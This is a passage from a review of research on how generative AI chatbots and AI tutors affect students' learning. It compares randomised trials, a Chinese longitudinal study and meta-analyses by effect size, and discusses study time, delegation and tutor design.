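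The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed from the start. The automation group had answered 43% of questions correctly before the lesson, compared with 27% for the augmentation group. The sorting is also uncertain, because a language model that classified the same conversations put 18 students in the automation group instead of seven. The 20 students who used ChatGPT for both purposes did at least as well as those who only asked for help, which suggests that having AI do some of the writing needn't prevent learning.

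### Laboratory studies with no clear effect

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and found no overall effect. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could only browse the web, a second could also use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. All the students then took a 15-question exam without AI and earned more for better answers.

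Contractor and Reyes estimate an effect of 0.04 SD for ChatGPT and −0.12 SD for ChatGPT with advice, both relative to browsing alone. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, so whatever they learned from it may have made up for the practice they missed.

Students who pasted practice questions into ChatGPT completed more of them but did worse in the exam. Women with high grades did this least and appeared to benefit most from ChatGPT with advice. The effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Franco and colleagues warn that AI could widen existing gaps. But the analysis of pasted questions was exploratory, and the students had again chosen how to use the chatbot.

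Programming experiments have also found little effect on average. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, report no overall effect in two laboratory studies. According to Contractor and Reyes, the studies involved 107 and 69 German university students learning Python with ChatGPT. They calculate gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD, neither statistically significant. They also describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The Codex group did 1.67 SD better during training but scored almost the same as the other group on an immediate test without Codex.

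### Giving up sooner

Using a chatbot could also make people less willing to struggle with a problem once the chatbot is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get a correct reply just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems.

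Participants could skip any problem. The researchers counted skipping as a sign of giving up, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

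The first result is probably too large because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with GPT-5, where weak participants could pass by asking it for answers. The second experiment fixed this by screening people on a pretest before they had any help, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD.

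That experiment found no reliable difference in skipping, although the other two did, so the evidence for lower persistence is weaker than the evidence for lower scores. In each experiment, extra skipping explains at most about half of the gap in correct answers, and the rest came from people who tried the problem and got it wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to seeing tasks finished in seconds, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also explain some of the skipping. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen.

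At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people who had access to GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. That group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%.

This is weaker evidence that asking for answers harms learning than it seems, even though the groups' pretest scores didn't differ reliably. The people who ignored GPT-5 did 12 percentage points better than the comparison group, although neither had any AI help. Ignoring a chatbot can't have taught them more about fractions than not having one, so they were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't pick up. Those who asked for answers may have been less so. People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, so there is no sign that hints taught them more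 than practising alone.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone had at most 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

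The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 SD. The sample was small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. As a group, the people without AI still learned more, and they also thought they had.

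Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
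| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code spent the most time and learned the least, so time on a task isn't enough if the assistant solves the problems. The group with the highest average, which had only two people, also had the assistant write their code but then asked questions about it. This resembles studying a bottom-out hint as a worked example.

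Groups of two to seven people are too small to support much more than that. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which uses the trial as evidence in a study of practice habits, therefore treats the average loss as causal and the differences between patterns as descriptive.

In two pilot studies on another recruitment website, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The main study used screen recordings to check for this. Liu and colleagues also recruited participants online and asked them not to use AI when it wasn't allowed, so some may have ignored the request.

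### Two years of chatbot use in China

These trials lasted from 15 minutes to a few weeks. Strömberg and colleagues followed students for up to 30 months, but they didn't assign anyone to use AI. They compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. The difference measures the effect of AI only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The students chose their own tools, most often the Chinese chatbots Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen.

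The 20% loss in monthly exams was small in the first month and reached its full size after about six months. In Türkiye, where the software already had the questions, a loss appeared within one session. Strömberg and colleagues think the Chinese pupils first had to learn how to get a chatbot to do their homework.

Entrance exams for high school and college showed losses of 24% and 18%, but only about two years after pupils started using AI. These figures depend on an unusual group, because pupils with two years' use by June 2025 had started by mid-2023, when very few pupils in the county used AI.

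The losses in ordinary exams also varied between pupils and subjects. Most of these figures come from a summary by The Decoder:

| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly AI use | 5% (up to one hour) | 30% (five hours or more) |
| School level | 17% (upper secondary) | 24% (lower secondary) |
| Earlier achievement | 16% (bottom third) | 24% (top third) |
| Sex | 18.4% (girls) | 21.6% (boys) |
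| Subject | 9% (Chinese) | 27% (social sciences) |

The losses were larger among pupils who used AI more each week, which is consistent with AI causing them, but pupils chose how much to use it and reported their hours only once, at the end of the period.

In standard deviations, the Chinese loss is roughly four to seven times as large as the Turkish loss, depending on whether the comparison uses scores within one subject or averages across subjects. A six-month effect could well be larger than the effect of a single session. Strömberg and colleagues stress that the losses are similar as percentages, at 20% in the Chinese study and 17% in the Turkish one.

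### Why the results differ

| Study | Learners and task | Chatbot | Effect on unassisted test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, essay on a new topic | GPT-4o | 0.28, then 0.21 after a week |
| Franco and colleagues | University students, Esperanto | ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students, mathematics practice | GPT-4 | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adults, fractions and reading | GPT-5 | −0.20 to −0.45 |
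| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers, new library | GPT-4o | −0.74 |
| Strömberg and colleagues (not randomised) | Pupils in grades 7 to 12, homework | Doubao, DeepSeek and others | About −0.7 within a subject |

**Study time.** Contractor and Reyes kept their students in a room with little else to do, so they had little reason to finish early. They warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to save time, and that the result wouldn't apply to them if so. The Chinese data support the warning, since pupils who used AI without cutting their homework time lost little. But the Esperanto students also had a set period for study and gained nothing, and the Turkish students did worse within a single session. A chatbot may help only if students spend enough time studying, but enough study time doesn't guarantee that it will.

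**The task.** The Middlebury students had to learn facts about an unfamiliar topic, which a chatbot can explain well. The Turkish students, the adults working on fractions and the programmers had to learn a skill, which takes practice, and a chatbot can do the practice for them. Small trials in medicine and dentistry partly fit this pattern. Contractor and Reyes calculate gains of 0.40 SD for medical students who used ChatGPT to review orthopaedics for a week and 0.52 SD for dental students who used it for an assignment on radiation biology. However, dental students practising operative skills gained more, 0.67 SD, when they had ChatGPT as well as instructional videos. They still had to do the procedures themselves, so the chatbot could explain the work but not do it for them.

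Whether a chatbot can do the assigned work matters more than the type of subject. In China, the largest losses were in the social sciences. Pupils could have used AI to explain the many facts in these subjects, but most seem to have used it to finish their homework.

The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, and the Esperanto students earned money for them. The online participants and the programmers got a flat fee, and the programmers were told to hurry. Of the two studies that rewarded correct answers, one found a gain and the other found no effect, while both flat-fee studies found losses. This may be a coincidence, but people with no reason to remember how to do fractions have little reason to turn down a chatbot's answer. Distant rewards don't seem to be enough, since the Chinese pupils faced exams that would decide which high school or college they could attend.

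Age can't be the main explanation for the differences in results. Younger pupils lost more than older ones in China, and the clearest gain was among undergraduates at a selective college, but the programmers, who were mostly aged 25 to 35, had one of the largest losses.

The studies differ most in how many people had the chatbot do the work for them. At Middlebury, 9% of ChatGPT users relied on it purely to do the writing, and another 27% did so in part. In the second fractions experiment, 61% mainly wanted answers, and in China 81% of AI users appeared to outsource their homework. Because of this, average results could differ as much as they do even if a chatbot had the same effect everywhere on people who used it in the same way.

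### A model of delegation

Contractor and Reyes set out a simple model of how this could happen. A student writing an essay puts effort into reading and writing, and learns from both:

knowledge = (return on reading × reading effort) + (return on writing × writing effort)

A student decides how hard to work by weighing the knowledge and the better essay she would gain against the burden of the effort, which grows faster the harder she works. A chatbot can help her gain more from reading by explaining things well. But if it writes the essay for her, her own work no longer improves what she hands in, so she puts less effort into both reading and writing.

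Suppose the chatbot makes each unit of reading effort 50% more productive, and set every other quantity in the model to 1. The equations then give these results:

| | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chatbot explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Chatbot explains and writes | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

In a hypothetical class, a chatbot raises learning by half for students who don't delegate the essay to it and cuts learning by a third for those who do. The class learns more on average if fewer than about 59% of students delegate, and less if more do. A trial in which 9% delegate and a county in which 81% do could therefore get opposite results that are both correct.

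In the model, students delegate more when the chatbot writes better essays, when they have other uses for their time, and when they care less about knowing the material. This is plausible, but Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, so its fit to those results isn't independent evidence for it. The model also assumes that students correctly judge what they stand to learn, but the Middlebury students' guesses about AI show how wrong such judgements can be.

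### Which explanations trials have tested

Comparisons between people who asked for explanations and people who asked for answers are all limited because people chose which to ask for. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly assigning some of them to use it differently. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did something like this.

Four of the interventions improved later test scores. The Turkish students who used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used GPT Base. Gallegos (2026) found a gain of 0.22 SD from written guidance, and Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found gains of 0.13 to 0.14 SD from having secondary-school pupils take notes. The largest effect was 0.78 SD, from Hou and colleagues (2026), who had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering. Students who followed a structured sequence of prompts learned far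 more than those who had only lecture slides, while students who used the same AI without the sequence learned hardly any more than the slides-only group.

The other two trials found no benefit. One compared ChatGPT with a guarded programming tutor. The other, the Esperanto experiment, is some evidence against the view that copying questions into a chatbot causes the harm, because the written advice reduced copying but didn't raise exam scores. Perhaps the students who stopped pasting questions didn't do anything more useful instead, much as students who stopped clicking through a tutoring system's hints didn't always start thinking about the problems.

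On balance, these experiments suggest that how people use a chatbot affects what they learn, but they don't show exactly why. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this evidence, points out that researchers have randomly assigned interfaces and types of feedback, not students' thought processes. A tutor that withholds answers may help because it makes students think harder, because it gives better hints, or because it keeps them working longer.

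These trials did not test the explanations based on time, stakes and task in this way. None randomly gave some students a fixed study period and let others leave when they had finished, or randomly chose which students to pay for what they remembered. Nor did any randomly assign the same people to learn facts or practise a procedure. All three experiments would be fairly easy to run. Until someone runs them, these explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways.

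### What newer models might change

Most students now use stronger models than the ones in these trials. The results of the fractions experiments should hold up best with newer models, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct solutions and a better model could hardly have supplied answers more easily. It is harder to predict how the Middlebury result would change. A newer model would explain CRISPR better than GPT-4o did, but it would also write a better essay, and in Contractor and Reyes's model that tempts more students to delegate.

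The Chinese data suggest that better chatbots don't necessarily do more harm. The loss after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, while the available chatbots improved a great deal. Strömberg and colleagues find the same decline when they look only at a fixed group of early users. Better explanations from the chatbots may have helped, or pupils and teachers may have learned to use AI more sensibly.

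## Controlled trials of language models set up as tutors

A language model can be set up as a tutor with just a page of instructions, or with course materials, software checks and a teacher in the room as well. Several large trials of such tutors have found gains of about 0.3 SD on tests taken without AI. Most of these trials changed several things at once, so it is less clear what produced the gains.

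Good trials are still scarce. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any outcome for the learner or the task. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed research on AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026 and found strong causal evidence in just 52 of 1,686 papers.

### Two prompts and an hour of tutoring

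*StudentBench*, the GRE preparation study described earlier, used very little teaching design. After a first test, Northcutt and colleagues had each model teach by typed chat for an hour. In the prompt, they told each model to teach and "not to hand over answers", but didn't specify a teaching method.

The 2,383 participants were adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, who were recruits from the student careers platform Handshake and earned $50 for a session. Some had an AI tutor, some had a human tutor on a video call, and some had no tutor. Straight afterwards they all took a second test alone, with new questions. These were the average advantages over no tutoring, in percentage points:

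| | Quantitative section | Verbal section | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.15 |
| Human tutors | 6.3 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

A gain of 6.15 points amounts to between one and two more correct answers out of 27, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations of students' starting scores.

Northcutt and colleagues call AI and human tutoring statistically equivalent, which means that the plausible range for the difference between them falls within a margin considered too small to matter. They set a generous margin of about 4.1 points, two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring. After further adjustments, the plausible range was well within that margin, from 2.2 points in the human tutors' favour to 1.0 in the AI tutors'.

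The study did not establish equivalence for the Verbal section alone, where human tutors led by 2.2 points and could plausibly have led by 4.3. The sample of human tutoring was also small, with 140 sessions and nine tutors in each section, though the overall result held when the researchers left out any one tutor.

The researchers kept 2,469 sessions and excluded 1,441 records, including 612 because the student's first score was too low or too high and 267 because the student put too little effort into the tests. They excluded another 186 mainly because the student had barely used the AI tutor. This rule applied only to the AI group, but restoring nearly all of these records hardly changed the group's average gain, so the rule doesn't explain the result.

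*StudentBench* required students to complete the full hour, so it can't show how the same tutors would do with students who are free to stop early. Handshake AI funded the study, and participants were recruited through Handshake. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

The choice of model made no detectable difference to students' gains. The 12 AI tutors that taught both sections produced average gains of 12.1 to 16.0 points, a spread that chance could explain. The cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, and the most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21. Experienced GRE tutors strongly preferred the lesson plans of Anthropic's Opus models, but students taught by Opus 5 gained slightly less than average.

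More detailed teaching instructions made no statistically reliable difference, though the groups were too small or too different in timing to rule out a real effect. The longer prompts told the tutor to diagnose each misconception and have students attempt problems before getting hints. In a pilot with three models, students gained 8.9 points with these prompts and 14.3 with short ones. Two other models later did better with the long prompts.

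### Tutors built for a course

Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested an AI tutor designed for an undergraduate physics course. In their crossover design, each student experienced both the tutor and active-learning classes, where students work on problems instead of only listening. Such classes are a harder comparison than an hour of unrelated videos. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* reports that students learned more with the tutor than in the classes.

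The students took the test immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether the advantage lasted. Contractor and Reyes also point out that students could choose how long to spend on the material. The result therefore reflects both how well the tutor taught and how long students worked.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in English schools of Medly, a tutoring platform for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils aged 13 to 15 revised a biology, chemistry or physics topic that their class had already covered. For four weeks, one group did a 30-minute Medly activity each week, in which the platform set exam-style questions, marked written answers against exam-board criteria and adjusted the difficulty. The other group had 30 minutes a week to revise the same topic with anything except Medly.

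The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the comparison group, an effect of 0.33 SD. Some of the comparison group used other revision websites, but all of them had to organise their own revision, while Medly gave pupils exact instructions each week. Giving the comparison group a well-chosen worksheet might therefore have closed part of the gap.

The main weakness is that 31% of the pupils never took the final test, leaving 644 of the original 929. The comparison group lost more pupils (33%) than the Medly group (28%). If the pupils who left the two groups differed in ability or motivation, the real effect could be larger or smaller than 0.33 SD. The test was also short and written for the trial. An AI program marked it, but class teachers could change the marks and may have known which pupils had used Medly. Harrison and colleagues treat the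 result as provisional.

Teachers from only six of the 39 teacher-run trials returned a survey about how they had used Medly. In four of these trials, pupils used it during lessons rather than for homework. Some of the gain may therefore depend on having a teacher nearby to keep pupils working.

### Tutors working alongside teachers

Other trials included human involvement by design. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, describe one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). It tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools over seven weeks. When a pupil started a tutoring chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM. Seventeen expert human tutors reviewed LearnLM's messages before they reached the pupil.

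Pupils tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors on every learning measure, and better on new topics. This is promising, but the model worked with an expert who could stop a wrong explanation or an answer given too early. A pupil using a chatbot at home has no one to do this. Using an expert also doesn't remove the main cost of tutoring, since a person still has to read every message.

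Walker and colleagues summarise a larger trial that the LearnLM team ran in Sierra Leone with the organisation Fab AI (2026). It covered 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their mathematics lessons. They set the objectives and supplied prompts, pupils worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the class then discussed the work. Pupils taught this way scored 0.258 SD higher than pupils who had standard lessons.

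The chatbot sessions took place in ordinary mathematics lessons, so extra teaching time probably doesn't explain the gain. But pair work, clear objectives and class discussion could all help without AI. The gain was larger among pupils who were already better at mathematics, so the programme may have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a similar combination in Nigeria, where teachers guided students' use of Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes. The chatbot's own effect is even harder to isolate here, because students who attended got extra lessons as well as a teacher and a chatbot.

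### Tools designed by university instructors

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to test AI tools over whole university courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply-chain management. Instructors designed their own tools, with training and technical help from the research team.

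The researchers analysed the tools used in 30 classes, most of which combined several types. Twenty-five classes had an assistant that explained course material or answered questions about deadlines and policies, 19 had a coach that guided students without giving away the answer, 18 had a tutor for practice and exam preparation, and 8 had simulated clients or executives for students to question.

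Li and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to introduce their tools immediately or a term later, and compared each class's exam scores with its scores in earlier terms. If a class with a new tool scores 0.4 SD above its earlier average, while classes still waiting score 0.1 SD above theirs, the estimated effect of the tool is 0.3 SD. This method accounts for differences in exam difficulty between courses and for changes that affect all classes in the same term.

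The estimated effect was 0.32 SD based on individual students' scores and 0.26 SD based on class averages. The lower figure is probably more reliable because, in classes with AI tools, the individual scores left out students who hadn't agreed to share their data, while the class averages included everyone enrolled. Both estimates are imprecise, and the class-level effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51 SD.

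The researchers counted only supervised, in-person exams, most of them on paper. This is a strength, but they adopted the rule after the trial had begun, when they found that some courses allowed AI in assessments. The rule removed ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). They also left two classes out of the main analysis because their instructors hadn't properly introduced the tools. Analyses that included those two classes gave similar results.

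A bigger concern is that instructors knew whether they had introduced a tool. A slightly easier exam would look like a gain in learning. Many of the people who designed the tools also co-wrote the paper. The researchers reduced the risk, but did not remove it, by requiring instructors to name the exam scores they would use before they learned their assignment, and by excluding classes that made major changes to their exams.

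In a survey, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse, and students most often praised the tools for practice and exam preparation. But fewer than half of the students responded, and course evaluations didn't improve overall. Liking a tool is also not good evidence of learning from it. In the English study by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) mentioned earlier, pupils found a chatbot more helpful than taking notes but learned less from it.

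Instructors designed every tool in Li and colleagues' trial, so it can't show that instructors design better tools than companies or researchers do. It also can't show which of the many tools worked. Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors designing tools for their own students, and contrast this with the poor results of generic or centrally designed tools. But pupils also gained from Medly, which was not made by individual teachers for their own classes.

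Walker and colleagues describe a semester-long trial by Chen and colleagues (2025) with 155 students in an American university mathematics course. A language-model tutor that gave feedback on students' proofs improved their homework but had no significant effect on exams taken without AI. Unlike the Turkish students with unrestricted GPT-4, its users did not do worse on those exams.

### Teaching designs compared with ordinary chatbots

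Most of these trials compare an AI tutor with a human tutor, ordinary teaching or no tutoring. To test whether a particular teaching design helps, researchers need to compare chatbots with and without it. The Turkish trial did this and found that a version with teacher-designed hints protected students' exam scores. Other comparisons are less favourable to such guardrails.

Walker et al. conclude that educational tools do not always beat general-purpose chatbots. They describe experiments by Cao et al., Fütterer et al., Rotter et al. and Fischer et al. that varied what a chatbot could do or when students could use it. *AI literacy over tool design* (Azimi, 2026) reports a small comparison in a data-analysis course at Delft University of Technology. Bassner et al. (2026) compared ChatGPT with a tutor that could not write code for students.

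| Study | Learners | With more structure or limits | With fewer | Result of more structure or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | Teacher-designed hints, no direct answers | Standard GPT-4 | 0.18 SD higher |
| Rotter and colleagues | 105 university students in Spain | Software decides when the chatbot is available | Chatbot always available | Higher scores |
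| Fütterer and colleagues | 241 German pupils | Prompts about study strategies or the subject's usefulness | Standard ChatGPT | No reliable difference |
| Bassner and colleagues | Programming learners | Tutor that can't write code | ChatGPT | No reliable difference |
| Azimi | 33 master's students | Limited hints, no code | Any AI tool | About the same |
| Cao and colleagues | 199 American college students | Encouragement and hints before the answer | Answer and explanation at once | Lower scores |
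| Fischer and colleagues | 334 German university students | Chatbot available after ten minutes | Chatbot available throughout | Lower scores |

Rotter's students did better with timed access to a chatbot than with unrestricted access, but no better than students who had no chatbot. The Turkish students given hints also only matched those without AI.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that, in Bassner's study, a tutor prevented from writing code and an unrestricted assistant both raised scores on the task, but neither increased what people learned. The restriction evidently doesn't guarantee that students learn to code.

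Students in Cao's experiment received the answer as feedback on their practice, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the Turkish one. Students can use an answer to correct a mistake after attempting a problem, but seeing it first can replace the attempt. This resembles the earlier finding that a bottom-out hint can serve as a worked example. A rule that forbids a tutor from giving answers also prevents it from giving them after an attempt.

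Walker and colleagues suggest that the hints may also explain the differences. Teachers supplied the Turkish tutor's hints for each problem, while Cao's chatbot generated its own and Fütterer's added only general prompts to the same material. That would fit VanLehn's conclusion about older tutoring systems that the content of the help matters more than its form. But the studies also differ in age group, subject and model, so the explanation is still a guess.

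Azimi's study included no statistical tests and was too small to show that the two approaches are equally good, but it shows how limiting hints can go wrong. Students could ask for 25 hints in each session. Some used most of them on the first problems and had few left for the hard ones, while others finished with most of theirs unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

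### Changing what the student does

Some of the more successful experiments gave students a task instead of only restricting the model. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Pupils in the combined condition could ask the chatbot for a summary but still had to write notes. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot.

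Two studies also tried to change how students worked. In the construction-engineering study by Hou and colleagues, a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78 SD, and in Gallegos's study, written guidance raised them by 0.22 SD. Guidance doesn't always work, as the Esperanto experiment showed. One reason is that students follow only some of it. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of an undergraduate statistics course, students with guidance wrote longer messages and had longer conversations with the chatbot. But they followed the advice on active learning only 26% of the time, compared with 11% for students without guidance, and that difference could be due to chance.

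Software can instead require the student to make an effort and respond to it. Hou, Lee and colleagues built a programming tutor that starts with a question, gives more help each time the student fails to make progress, and gives less as soon as she progresses. If she stays stuck, it eventually supplies the answer, but only for the decision she is stuck on. 131 adults each used this tutor, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that only asked questions, with a different Python task for each tool.

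The adaptive tutor asked people to make as many decisions as the question-only tutor did, but frustrated them less. It also gave away the full answer in only one session in 16, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. A tutor that gives a little help may therefore be better at leaving the rest of the exercise to the student than one that tries to give none. The researchers measured effort, frustration and what people delegated, but not learning, so we don't yet know whether people learn more with the adaptive tutor.

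### How much credit the design deserves

In *StudentBench*, a cheap model did about as well as an expensive one, and longer teaching prompts had no reliable benefit. Supporters of generative tutors often say that the teaching design, rather than the model, decides the outcome. The first result supports the part about the model, but the second doesn't support the part about teaching design. With about 160 sessions for each tutor, the study could also have missed differences of a few points between models. The model clearly matters at some level, because a tutor has to be able to solve a problem to explain it.

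"Design" is also too broad an explanation for the results, because it can mean withholding answers, choosing the exercises, having a teacher check the replies or setting aside time to study. The trials that found gains usually combined several of these.

The evidence that withholding answers explains the results on its own is weak. Comparisons with ordinary chatbots have produced mixed findings, and guardrails work only if students keep them on. Hou, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched the guardrails off when they had the option.

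Scheduled study time may be an underrated cause of the gains. *StudentBench* kept students at work for an hour, Medly gave students a weekly activity, and the pupils in Sierra Leone used the chatbot in lessons. The Middlebury students gained about as much in a set period using ordinary ChatGPT with no teaching design, although the Turkish students with unrestricted GPT-4 did not. A gain of 0.3 SD in a scheduled session is therefore not by itself evidence that the tutor's instructions worked.

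The effect of supervision is just as hard to separate from that of the software. Human tutors reviewed LearnLM's messages in Britain, and teachers ran the lessons in Sierra Leone. None of these trials randomly assigned students to use the same software with or without supervision, which would test how much supervision contributes.

Some of these results could depend on who volunteered. The GRE students had signed up for a paid study and passed checks on their effort. Students in the 19-university trial were taking a regular course, so unusual keenness probably doesn't explain their gain. Their instructors, however, had volunteered to redesign part of their teaching and received months of support. A university that gave the same tools to reluctant instructors might see much less benefit.

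An experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), which Walker and colleagues summarise, comes closer to separating the effect of an AI tutor from that of a mastery rule. In the experiment, 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools practised mathematics on the same platform. The researchers gave some students, chosen at random, an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. Separately, they assigned some to the mastery rule, under which students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

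The AI tutor did not improve overall results on a later test. With the mastery rule, it helped students on one type of question they had practised, but not on the broader test. Students with the AI tutor also worked more slowly and completed fewer questions. These students already had a platform that gave them exercises, and reading the tutor's explanations may have left less time for practice.

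## Putting the two sets of effect sizes on one scale

VanLehn's average effect for step-based tutoring systems was 0.76 SD. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials of generative AI and found an average effect of 0.19 SD. The two averages come from very different collections of studies, so they don't show that the older software teaches four times as well.

### What the 0.19 average contains

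Contractor and Reyes included only randomised trials with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI, and a test that students took without help. They left their own experiment out of the average. Given the spread of results, the true average could plausibly be from 0.08 to 0.29 SD.

VanLehn counted only the largest effect from each study, while Contractor and Reyes averaged the results within each trial. Their figure is more comparable to the 0.31 SD that Ma and colleagues found for tutoring systems in studies with random assignment. This comparison reduces the gap from 0.57 to 0.12 SD, which is small enough that the choice of subjects, tests and comparison groups could explain it.

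The 0.19 also combines results from very different tools: ordinary ChatGPT, the Turkish tutor with teachers' hints, the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone and AI feedback on physics homework in a Chinese high school. It is therefore not an estimate for general-purpose chatbots alone or for generative tutors alone. The entry rules excluded the studies with some of the largest losses, because Shen and Tamkin tested professionals, Liu and colleagues tested adults recruited online, and Strömberg and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use AI.

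Small trials raise the average. Here is a rough calculation that averages the published estimates within each trial and then counts every trial equally:

| Students in the trial | Trials | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 7 | about 0.36 |
| More than 200 | 7 | about 0.09 |

Trial size may not explain the difference, because four of the seven small trials involved medical or dental students and none of the large ones did. But effects were also smaller in larger trials of human tutoring, so 0.19 is probably optimistic for a large programme.

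### A benchmark for standardised tests

Matthew Kraft collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised education trials that used standardised tests. The median effect was 0.10 SD. Contractor and Reyes cite this figure to argue that the 0.28 SD gain in their own study is large.

The comparison overstates their result. Their first test had five questions about a single topic, and students took it minutes after studying. In the group without AI, one study session raised scores by 1.02 SD, several times what Chung and colleagues counted as a year's progress at school. A standard deviation on this test therefore represents much less learning than one on a broad test.

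Kraft's median is a fairer benchmark for results such as the 0.13 SD that Kulik and Fletcher found for tutoring systems on standardised tests. There are few such results for generative AI. One of the closest comes from the Nigerian after-school programme, whose students scored 0.21 SD higher in their school's regular end-of-term English exam. That is a good result, but the students also had extra lessons with a teacher.

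### The large averages for ChatGPT

Some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report much higher figures for ChatGPT. Wang and Fan (2025) found an average effect of 0.87 SD across 51 studies, and Deng and colleagues (2025) found 0.70 SD across 62. Liu, Zuo and Lu (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*, found 0.58 SD. Taken literally, the two highest figures would mean ChatGPT is more effective than software built to tutor, which had a median effect of 0.66 SD in Kulik and Fletcher's review.

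Springer Nature retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editor's confidence in its analysis and conclusions. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* had already listed the paper's problems, including many mistakes in copying data from the original studies. By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

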